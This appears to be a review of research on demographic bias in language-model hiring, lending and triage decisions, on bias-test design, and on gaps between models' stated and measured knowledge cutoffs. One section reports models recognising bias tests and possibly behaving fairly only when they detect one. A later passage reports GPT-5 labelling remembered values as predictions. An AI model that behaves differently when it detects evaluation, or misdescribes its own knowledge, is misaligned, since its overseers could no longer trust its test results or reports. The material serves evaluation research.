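Smaller gaps are easy to mistake for patterns. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* made 108 comparisons between racial groups in text-only diagnosis. GPT-5 had no significant differences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had three, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had one. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 108 independent comparisons would be significant by chance. Small gender effects can still matter in a large service. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites a study based on more than 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital, in which a model rated otherwise identical cases as less severe about 2.1% more often when the patient was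 female.

### Lending

There is less evidence on lending, and most of it comes from tests that include loans among other decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran, whose shortlisting result appears in the first section, also tested lending and triage with names as the only cue. Young and Matthews report that none of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance was significant after correction.

In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) found larger effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used 70 requests, 11 of them financial, such as approving a mortgage, raising a credit limit or paying an insurance claim. They varied the person's age, gender and background in each request and recorded the probability of a "yes". Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans.

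Huijzer and Chen express the effects in log odds, which are easier to understand as probabilities. Their figures imply that, on a typical request in English, GPT-4o would approve a European-American man with a probability of about 88.3% if he were 65 and 90.5% if he were 25. For GPT-3.5, which approved fewer requests, the probabilities would be 52.0% and 56.6%. These estimates combine all 70 requests, so a lender cannot tell from them how large the gap is for loans.

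A matched test also misses an important source of inequality in lending because it holds income, debts and credit history constant, and these differ between groups in real populations. Gao and colleagues cite research by Fuster and colleagues, which found that more accurate predictions from conventional machine learning widened disparities between racial groups in credit markets. A language model could treat two identical files equally and still approve one group far less often because of how much weight it gives to, say, a short credit history. A lender therefore needs to compare selection rates between groups of real applicants as well as run a matched test.

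Some researchers vary many details at once and use regression to estimate the effect of each. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) presented GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 10,000 choices between two fictitious immigrants who differed randomly in nine respects, including education, occupation and country of origin. Both models relied most on employment plans, as people had in an earlier experiment, but also showed biases about nationality. This design can show how much a trait affects decisions compared with legitimate factors. A lender could use it to compare the effect of age with that of income.

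### Dialect, stated identity and age

A name can suggest class or age as well as race, and a model may not connect it with any group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to infer a user's race from different cues. With names, Llama 3.1 identified Black users 4.7% to 11.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.6% to 35.6% of the time. With dialect, Llama 3.1 identified them 14.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 9.7% of the time. A test that finds no gap between names may therefore have used names that the model did not associate with race. For this reason, Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group.

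Hofmann and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that language models made racially biased decisions about speakers based on their dialect alone. Later tests have mostly measured something other than decisions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared how dialect and stated identity affected the content of the answers users received. When a user's profile stated that they were Black, for example, one model dropped its academic tone and added "Good luck with your sales work". That is a difference in treatment, but it does not show whether a model would refuse the same person a loan. The effect of dialect on current models' decisions is still largely unmeasured for agents that read cover letters or patients' messages.

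Stating a person's group removes uncertainty about which group the model infers, but may prompt unusually careful answers. Huijzer and Chen's results suggest that stating the group can either strengthen or weaken a model's preference. In English, GPT-4o's preference for African Americans over European Americans was about twice as strong when the prompt stated the background as when only a name implied it. For Moroccans, the preference was close to zero when the prompt stated the background but clear when a name implied it. A builder should test with the cues that appear in the agent's real files. If applications contain names but don't state race, a test that states race doesn't measure how the agent responds to those names.

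Applications usually show age through dates, such as the graduation years that Bone and colleagues varied. Huijzer and Chen instead stated ages of 25, 45 or 65, and also found a preference for younger people. Stating the age avoids suggesting that the person's career has progressed slowly, but few job applications state an age.

### Photographs

Models that accept images can also respond to a face. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight such models 1,505 photographs of adults and asked 69 questions about each photograph, on hiring, law and health care. Some questions supplied the relevant facts, such as that a candidate was qualified. For others, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, the correct answer was "Cannot tell" because a face can't show it.

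The average gap between groups in unfavourable answers ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 to 6.2 for Llama 3.2 Vision. Khazaie and colleagues found a more serious problem in how often models judged people from their faces at all. Llama 3.2 Vision gave an unsupported answer to 99% of the questions that a photograph could not settle, with a gap of only 0.7 points between groups. Ovis2.5, the best model by this standard, gave such answers 5.4% of the time.

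The photographs show different people, so they also differ in expression, lighting and quality, and the comparison is less strict than one that changes only a name. But the result for Llama shows that a small gap between groups is not enough, because an agent that guesses everyone's occupation or state of health from a photograph is unfit to make the decision even if it treats the groups alike.

### Biased associations in models that pass explicit tests

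Models can also do well on a stereotype benchmark and still make stereotyped choices. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, and it correctly declined to choose a person on 98% of them. They then adapted a psychological test of people's automatic associations, giving eight models from 2023 and 2024 lists of words and asking them to attach one of two group labels to each word. In one example, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

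Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. They also asked for decisions that required comparing people. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then had to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. It more often recommended the White candidate as the executive. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations, but also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

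The word test probably exaggerates racial bias, because a model that must choose a label for every word can turn a slight preference into a score of eight to nothing, and because "black" has unpleasant meanings unrelated to race. The bias was smaller when the labels were African or Arab names. The decision test is closer to an agent's work, but GPT-4 wrote the candidates' profiles, so they were not identical, and one of them always had to get the lesser job. The findings are good evidence that a high BBQ score is not enough to establish that a model is fair in hiring, but they do not show how large its selection-rate gap would be.

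### Which groups gain and lose

Only some of these results show bias against minorities. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, for instance in negotiating the price of a car. Names associated with Black women received the least favourable outcomes, whereas Black women scored highest in An and colleagues' résumé test. The models date from about the same period, so the difference in task probably explains much of the difference in results.

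A single model can also treat minority groups differently from one another. In Huijzer and Chen's test, GPT-3.5 was more likely to approve African Americans than European Americans, but less likely to approve people of Turkish background. This held in English and Dutch, whether a person's background was implied by a name or stated directly. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Black dental patients a slightly worse prognosis than White patients, and Asian patients a slightly better one. In China, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that Qwen recommended hospital transfers more often for uninsured patients, but estimated a lower need for pain medication in women.

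The direction of bias is more consistent for age and disability. Models from 2023 to 2026 put older people at a disadvantage in tests by Bone and colleagues, Huijzer and Chen, and Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues also found unfavourable decisions about disabled people, as did *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. An employer that tests only for race and gender bias, the types most of these studies examine, could therefore miss bias against the groups most likely to be disadvantaged.

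## Why two bias tests of the same model can disagree

Tests of similar models have found advantages for women and Black applicants, penalties for the same groups, and no gap. The tests used different models, applications and questions, so comparing their results does not show which difference matters. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) isolated one of these differences by giving the same models the same cases in several formats. Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) checked whether Lukk's result held for hiring, lending and triage.

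### The charitable-aid study

Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and signed them with names that suggested a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals side by side, and divided $10,000 among several people.

Changing the format from ratings to rankings turned an advantage for Asian claimants into a penalty. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants had smaller advantages. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower than White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions lower, though the margin of error included zero, and Black claimants showed no difference. All these effects are small. When the models divided the money, people who blamed an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more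 than people who blamed their own choice, several times the largest racial gap.

Lukk also presented the lists in two ways. Transparent lists repeated one appeal under different names, so that only race or gender differed, while disguised lists also varied the circumstances. On transparent lists, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, and the average racial gap was $36. On disguised lists, equal splits almost disappeared and the gap rose to $121. Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate the disparities that models produce in more realistic conditions.

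The rise may be partly an artefact, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Once a model stops splitting the money equally, for whatever reason, chance alone will leave some groups with more than others.

### The test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of the three fields, they took 12 invented applications from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and put 40 names on each, five for every combination of race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, decided yes or no on each one (whether to shortlist a candidate, approve a loan or send a patient to urgent care), and ranked lists of four, with ties allowed.

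Before collecting any data, the researchers chose a main test: whether the difference between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. They also planned 36 comparisons across the three fields, the three formats and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men), and corrected the results for the number of tests. Fixing the plan in advance stops researchers from searching the results for a striking comparison and presenting it as the one they meant to make.

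The reversal did not appear. On the main test, the gap differed between formats by 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.15 to +0.17. None of the 36 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. In the ratings, Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants for jobs and 0.045 points higher for loans, about half the advantage Lukk found. Either difference would have been significant if it had been the only one tested, so a small preference remains possible.

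### Telling a clean result from a weak test

A test may find no bias because the model treats groups alike or because the test could not have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran used several safeguards to tell these two cases apart.

Their disguised lists contained four applications of different quality, with one name from each racial group. If the stronger applications had more often carried White names, the test would have mistaken quality for race, so they balanced the lists. This is one arrangement that does so:

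| List | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, listed 1st | Black, 2nd | Hispanic, 3rd | Asian, 4th |
| 2 | Black, 3rd | White, 4th | Asian, 1st | Hispanic, 2nd |
| 3 | Hispanic, 4th | Asian, 3rd | White, 2nd | Black, 1st |
| 4 | Asian, 2nd | Hispanic, 1st | Black, 4th | White, 3rd |

Across the four lists, each race appears once at each quality level and once in each position. No single list looks like a test of race, but the average over many lists shows whether race matters.

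Placebo lists were arranged the same way, but all four names came from one racial and gender group. The researchers divided these names into arbitrary groups and compared the groups as if they were races. Any gap between them is a false positive, so it shows how large a gap the method produces by chance. Lukk's $121 would be easier to interpret alongside a placebo gap.

To check that the analysis could find a real bias, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis estimated disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 as 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly above zero. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, with margins of error that included zero. The test can therefore find moderate biases reliably, but it could miss the ranking penalty in Lukk's study, which is between 0.05 and 0.10.

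A detection floor is the smallest true effect that a test would detect 80% of the time. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the floor is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate. The standard error for hiring rankings was 0.090 positions, so the floor was about 0.25 positions.

| Field | Floor for ratings, in points | Floor for rankings, in positions |
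|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.251 |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |
| Largest racial effect in Lukk's study | 0.090 | 0.067 |

An effect as large as Lukk's was detectable from the ratings in every field, but from the rankings in none. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore gave the models 3,000 more hiring lists and ran an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out every effect beyond a margin set beforehand, here the 0.067 positions from Lukk's study, whereas an ordinary test checks whether they rule out zero. With the extra lists, the estimate was +0.008 positions and the standard error 0.027. The test's 90% interval is 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or about −0.036 to +0.052. Both ends are inside the margin, so a penalty of the published size is unlikely in hiring.

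This exclusion covers only the comparison between Black and White applicants, whereas the ranking penalty in Lukk's study fell on Asian claimants and, less certainly, Hispanic ones. The researchers also disclose that they decided to collect the extra lists after seeing the first estimate. They collected none for lending or triage, so the test could have missed a penalty of 0.067 positions there. A lender or hospital whose agent ranks people side by side cannot rely on the hiring result.

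The null result doesn't show that Lukk was wrong about charitable aid, either. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's own appeals to their five models, both effects appeared in the original direction, though neither was clearly different from zero. They suspect that something in the appeals produces the reversal, but could not say what. Part of the reversal may also come from forcing models to rank equal cases.

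### Where the applicant is listed

The order of the list had a clearer effect than race or gender. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was within the margin of error, so position mattered about as much as any demographic trait, or more. If a test always listed White applicants first, the effect of position would look like racial bias.

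Answer order affects other models much more. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, gave BBQ questions to twelve models, most of them designed to return a choice and its probability instead of text. Swapping the first two answers changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model. Labels can have a similar effect. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) traced much of one model's success with first-listed résumés to a tendency to choose the label "A".

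A test can also show a false gap when the groups' applications differ in quality, as Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own study. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to score about 0.4 points lower than White ones. But the schedule for this part of the study had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, while the ones with White names averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the wording had almost no effect.

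### When a model recognises the test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. When the models chose from a set of possible purposes, they identified every transparent list as a test of fairness or bias. When they answered in their own words, they identified 89% of the transparent lists this way.

A model that shows no bias on a transparent test may treat the groups alike everywhere, or only when it recognizes that a prompt resembles a bias test. In use, an agent is almost never given one application under four names, so a builder cannot tell from the transparent test how the agent will behave.

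There is some evidence that models respond differently to prompts that look like tests. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) had six open models continue text about people with traits such as long hair or a moustache. When the prompt mentioned gender or took the form of an instruction, the models became more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". But these were small, older models choosing pronouns, so the result may not apply to models choosing applicants.

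Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits in the aid study. The models may detect the test, they may have learned careful answers to similar prompts in training, or they may be right to treat identical appeals equally. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations with lists in which the four applicants shared a race and gender and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models gave tied ranks on all of these lists, just as they did when only race differed. This suggests that ties are a response to identical content, but the models also described 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood lists as fairness tests, so the experiment could not separate the effect of identical content from the effect of recognising a test. The instructions also allowed ties between equal applications, so a tie was the correct answer and does not show how the model would choose between unequal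 ones.

Disguised lists avoid most of this problem, although recognition is also difficult to measure. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they classified 70% of disguised lists as fairness tests, but also 74% of placebo lists, which contained no demographic comparison. When they described the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of disguised lists and 5% of placebo lists as fairness tests, so the multiple-choice options apparently prompted that answer. A model's later description of a request also does not show that recognition influenced its original decision.

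### Why other studies find larger gaps

The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Of the 14 models in the résumé test by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured White names. But tests of the same recent model can also give different results. Qwen3.5-397B advanced Black-named applicants 1.04 percentage points more often in the test by Gao and colleagues, while the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, including Qwen3.5-397B, showed no overall gap in shortlisting. Gao and colleagues tested far more applications per model, so they could detect smaller differences in each one.

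Morla and colleagues, whose applications Vohra and Ravikiran reused, found a small effect with four other models. Scores differed significantly between groups in four of 34 combinations of model, field and instructions, all four in hiring. In each of the four, applications with white men's names scored lowest, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. Differences this small may show up on a 100-point scale but be lost to rounding on a five-point scale.

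Studies that state a person's group often find larger gaps than those that use names. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which stated each candidate's demographic traits, found that post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2026 audit of six models, found that the stated label was the main cause of the gaps. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* found that the choice of cue could reverse the result. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users with some cues and less favourable with others.

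A cue meant to signal identity can also carry other information. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the male versions also contained words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions, the name, title and pronouns still raised men's estimates in some models, where they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap. An audit that attributed the whole gap to the applicant's stated gender would have overstated its effect.

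Vohra and Ravikiran also used short prompts, whereas *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points after adding realistic context.

Forcing a choice can turn a slight preference into a large gap. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, asked ten models to choose between equally qualified candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds. With no neutral option, the models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. This shows a consistent preference, but not how much better qualified an elite candidate would have to be to be chosen. Removing a neutral answer can also expose stereotypes. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an audit of Jev, a commercial decision model, that found no demographic effect and attributed this partly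 to a "don't know" option. They also cite a study in which removing that option turned abstentions into confident stereotyped answers.

The effect of reasoning settings is harder to assess because studies disagree. Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning off where they could. When they switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) similarly found that reasoning made judgments more consistent across demographic groups in three of five frontier models and less consistent in none. However, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models that predicted income, reoffending and missed credit payments. Across 41,404 pairs of cases that differed only in race or sex, reasoning removed 620 differences in the models' answers but created 3,508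 new ones.

However, the gap between groups grew in four of Pan and colleagues' nine combinations of model and task, shrank in four and barely changed in one. Changed answers can favour either group, so many cancel out in the average. Some may also have little to do with identity, because a long chain of reasoning could magnify any small change in wording. Testing a placebo change, such as a different hobby, would help show how often that happens.

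### What to ask of a bias score

A builder should not choose a model because it has the best score on one bias test. Guey and colleagues ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on the same ten models. Eight tests detected bias, but they did not agree on which models were most biased. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, the eight rankings scored 0.07, whereas random rankings would average 0.12. For example, Mistral Large showed no gender preference when it had to choose a candidate, the most balanced result of the nine models that answered. But it showed the strongest male stereotypes in two other tests, one of pronouns and one of written character descriptions. Most of the tests had only 12 to 40 items, so some of the disagreement is noise. But when the researchers added six weaker models, which differed more from one another, the rankings still did not agree.

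A developer's own score needs the same scrutiny, because a good BBQ result does not distinguish its model from others. In Guey and colleagues' test, all ten models scored within 0.01 of zero on BBQ-style questions about gender. A model can also give neutral answers while still favouring stereotypes. Jev answered "unknown" to 99.5% of the BBQ questions that lacked enough information, but Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the probabilities behind those answers were still skewed towards stereotypes.

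The developer should state the model version, language, demographic cue, question format and reasoning setting, and a builder should treat the score as evidence only about agents used under the same conditions. If the agent will rank applicants, the test should have the model rank them too, using the same applications for every group and presenting them in several orders. The developer should also report each group's selection rate and count refusals separately. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all of Guey and colleagues' forced choices between male and female candidates, which may be the right response but should not be scored as zero bias.

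A result of "no significant difference" means little without a margin of error and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. If a lender would object to a gap of two percentage points, the test must be able to detect a gap that small. The developer should also show that the test detects bias added on purpose and finds none between placebo groups, which should not differ.

A bias test should compare the spread between groups with the spread that chance alone would produce among the same number of scores. Six random scores spread further apart on average than two. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected ratio between the two spreads is 2.25 with no bias at all. Morla and colleagues at first compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two runs of the same case. They found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for substantial bias,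 but nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two.

Even a well-designed test on invented cases cannot replace results from real ones. Morla and colleagues describe their test as a screening tool and warn against using it as approval to deploy an agent, especially in triage, where wrongly judging an agent fair could leave urgent patients waiting.

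## Where a model's knowledge ends in time

The matched applications in the tests above contained nearly everything the model needed to decide, but an agent in use also relies on what its model learned in training about rules, prices, employers and treatments. If the model's stated cutoff is March 2026, its version of many facts may be much older, and it may also have learned some facts from after that date.

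### Old pages in new corpora

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of a measured cutoff, which it calls the effective cutoff. In its example, a person asks a model for tax advice. The developer states a cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code matches the 2022 version, so the advice is out of date.

Cheng and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text:

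perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | preceding tokens) ]

N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Suppose a ten-token sentence names a town's mayor in one token, and the model gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.5. If it gives the former mayor's name 0.8 and the present mayor's 0.2, the sentence has a perplexity of 1.91 with the former mayor's name and 2.19 with the present mayor's. The lower perplexity shows that the model learned the sentence with the former mayor's name better.

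The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and calculated each model's average perplexity on each month's versions. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's measured cutoff for Wikipedia. Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile had a measured cutoff of March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that corpus. RedPajama's measured cutoff was around mid-2019, although its corpus includes a copy from March 2023.

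Cheng and colleagues could search the RedPajama corpus for the reason because it is public. More than 80% of its Wikipedia documents matched versions from before 2023. Many of these older versions came from Common Crawl. A crawl made in 2023 collects whatever is online that year, including pages that nobody has updated since 2016. A corpus that combines several crawls is therefore weighted towards older text, even if the latest crawl is new.

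Imperfect deduplication makes this worse. It often misses versions of an article that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so old versions pile up. Falcon's web corpus excludes wikipedia.org, yet the model trained only on that corpus still fitted Wikipedia pages from about January 2020 best, because other sites had copied them. Removing copies can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile includes its 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design. A version of Pythia trained on the Pile without the repeats had an earlier measured cutoff, because older copies from the web then made up a larger share of the Wikipedia text.

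The models' perplexity on New York Times articles, by contrast, rose in early 2020, when their web data ended, as the stated dates would suggest. A newspaper article keeps its original text, whereas old copies of a Wikipedia page remain after it is revised. Eligibility rules, price lists and clinical guidelines are also revised, so a builder should expect a model's knowledge of them to be older than its knowledge of the news. However, all the models in the study are several years old, and developers of newer models may clean their data better.

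### Testing closed models with dated questions

Perplexity requires the probability of every token, which outsiders usually cannot get from a closed model. But they can ask the model about dated events and look for the point where its answers get worse. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, then selected 1,713 by hand, about seven for each week. They kept questions about events nobody could have predicted reliably and discarded those about scheduled events, such as holidays. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and its scores matched those of two human annotators well (κ of 0.81 and 0.83).

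An algorithm called PELT then divided the scores, in date order, into segments. It chooses the division that minimizes the error within the segments plus a fixed penalty for each break. Suppose a model's average scores over six months are 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and the error is the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean. With no break, the mean is 0.8 and the error is 2.98. With a break after the third month, the means are 1.5 and 0.1 and the error is 0.04. If the penalty is 0.5 per break, the total with one break is 0.54, compared with 2.98 with none. A second break would add another 0.5 and reduce the error by at most 0.04, so the algorithm chooses one break.

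For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the algorithm found a break in September 2023, although the stated cutoff was July 2024. The average score fell from 0.72 before the break to 0.19 after it. The model declined to answer only 32% of the questions about later events, and most of the answers it gave were wrong. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it gave September 2021, two years before the break.

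A single break can also make a gradual decline look sudden. On the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B averages 0.79 on events from 2022, 0.46 on those from 2023 and 0.24 on those from 2024. The model learned something about the months before its stated cutoff, but too little for an agent to rely on.

Claude Sonnet 4 has a stated cutoff of January 2025. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at a first break in February 2023, and to 0.05 at a second in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later material. But at least 13 of the 35 models they list have a break in February 2023, and the nine companies that made them are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training in the same month. Instead, the questions may have become harder from that point,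 or the web data that the companies share may cover later events less well.

Low scores can also reflect refusals. Post-training may teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its corpus contains the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after its second break, so the test doesn't show everything it had learned. For an agent, refusing is much safer than guessing. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, declined only 13% of questions about events after its break.

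Among the later models on the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro has a stated cutoff of January 2025 and a single break in December 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 has a stated cutoff of August 2025, but its score fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.21 for March 2025 and zero for June. A builder who relied on the August date would have expected about half a year of knowledge that the model barely had.

### Measured cutoffs of 2026 models

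In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested models released as recently as October 2026 on 9,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese about economic policy, industries and markets, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Blind guessing would score 25%. For each model, they fitted a line to its monthly scores that is level at first, slopes down and then levels off again. Their measured cutoff is the first month at the lower level. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times on resampled questions to see how much the cutoff moved, and the last column gives the middle 90% of those dates.

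| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026, earlier in some domains | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None given | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
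| Qwen3.8 27B | None given | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

Four older Qwen models, trained before most of these events, scored close to 25% throughout. This makes it unlikely that the newer models' scores fell because the later questions were harder.

The stated dates look much more accurate here than in the news test, partly because the two methods mark different points. PELT marks a drop in the average, whereas Li and colleagues mark the end of the decline. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the stated and measured cutoffs are both June 2026, but its accuracy began to fall in October 2025. An agent built on it might therefore be unreliable about rules from early 2026, even though Anthropic's stated date is correct.

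Both OpenAI models gave correct answers about facts from after their stated cutoffs. Accuracy fell to the lower level about two months after the stated cutoff for GPT-6 Astra and about four months after for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The date also depends on the subject. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the lower level in March 2026 for overall market movements, in June for industries and in August for economic policy. Li and colleagues found no decline for the prices of individual assets. A builder should therefore test a model on the kind of fact the agent will use. A hospital, for example, could write a few questions about each month's changes to its treatment guidelines and see from which month the answers become less accurate.

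Some matches between stated and measured dates are weaker than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37% for January 2025 and 27% for February, so it knew little about these subjects even before the cutoff. Its range also covers ten months. Li and colleagues tested only smaller models from Anthropic and Google, and the dates for those companies' strongest models could differ.

### Remembered outcomes in tests on past cases

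Builders often test an agent on old cases because they know how those cases ended. A lender might give it loan files from 2022 and check whether it would have rejected the borrowers who later defaulted. If the model learned what happened after 2022, the test partly measures its memory, and the agent will do worse on new applications. Financial researchers call this look-ahead bias.

Builders can try to prevent it by telling the model to answer as of a past date, or by asking it which cases it knows and leaving those out. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both safeguards with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about American economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026.

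Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous value. The researchers therefore measured knowledge with 1,340 controlled facts. These consist of the figures for which repeating the previous month's value would be wrong, and all the interest-rate decisions, with rises, cuts and unchanged rates weighted equally. Guessing would score about 27%.

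GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly. In a separate question about each of the 2,226 facts, it had to choose both a value and either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". It chose "I know this value" for only 38% of the facts. Its values were correct for 95% of those facts, but still correct for 61% of the rest. For example, it chose "I do not know this value" for Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but gave the correct price, $55.51.

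The date instruction changed how GPT-5 labelled its answers but did not remove its knowledge of the values. When the researchers told it to assume it was the end of the previous month and predict the value, the share of answers labelled as prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For values from months before its measured cutoff, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions, and 82% of those were right. After the cutoff, its accuracy was 39%. A bank that tested the model only on the earlier period would overestimate how well it forecasts.

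Leaving out the facts that GPT-5 claimed to know did not solve the problem either. It was still correct on 75% of the remaining facts from before its measured cutoff, compared with 33% of those from after it.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, but Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. Its answers were close to the published figure 87% of the time for results reported before the model's knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results reported after its measured cutoff. In a second test, four models ranked American shares and funds by their expected return over the coming month. Their rankings were clearly worse after the cutoff, relative to those of an older model given the same task. There was no significant change in the rankings for the Chinese market, or in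 the models' errors when they forecast earnings from company documents.

A corpus is unlikely to contain a private borrower's repayment record, but it may well contain news of the employer's closure, later interest rates or a collapse in local house prices. Any of these could improve a "prediction" of whether the borrower repaid. A lender should therefore choose test cases whose outcomes became known after the model's knowledge ended. It is not safe to use cases from just after the stated cutoff, because GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge included facts from up to four months after its own.

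A builder whose agent needs current facts should assume that the model's knowledge ends when its accuracy starts to fall. For a test on past cases, the builder should assume that it ends when the decline is complete, and add a margin. These two dates can be far apart. On FinDendro's figures, Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ended in mid-2021. Pęzik and colleagues found breaks on news questions in February and September 2023, and Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023.

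### Decisions under a rule that has changed

An outdated fact does the most harm when it determines the decision and nothing in the case suggests that it is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The answer cited older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The question contained no date and did not seem to be about recent events.

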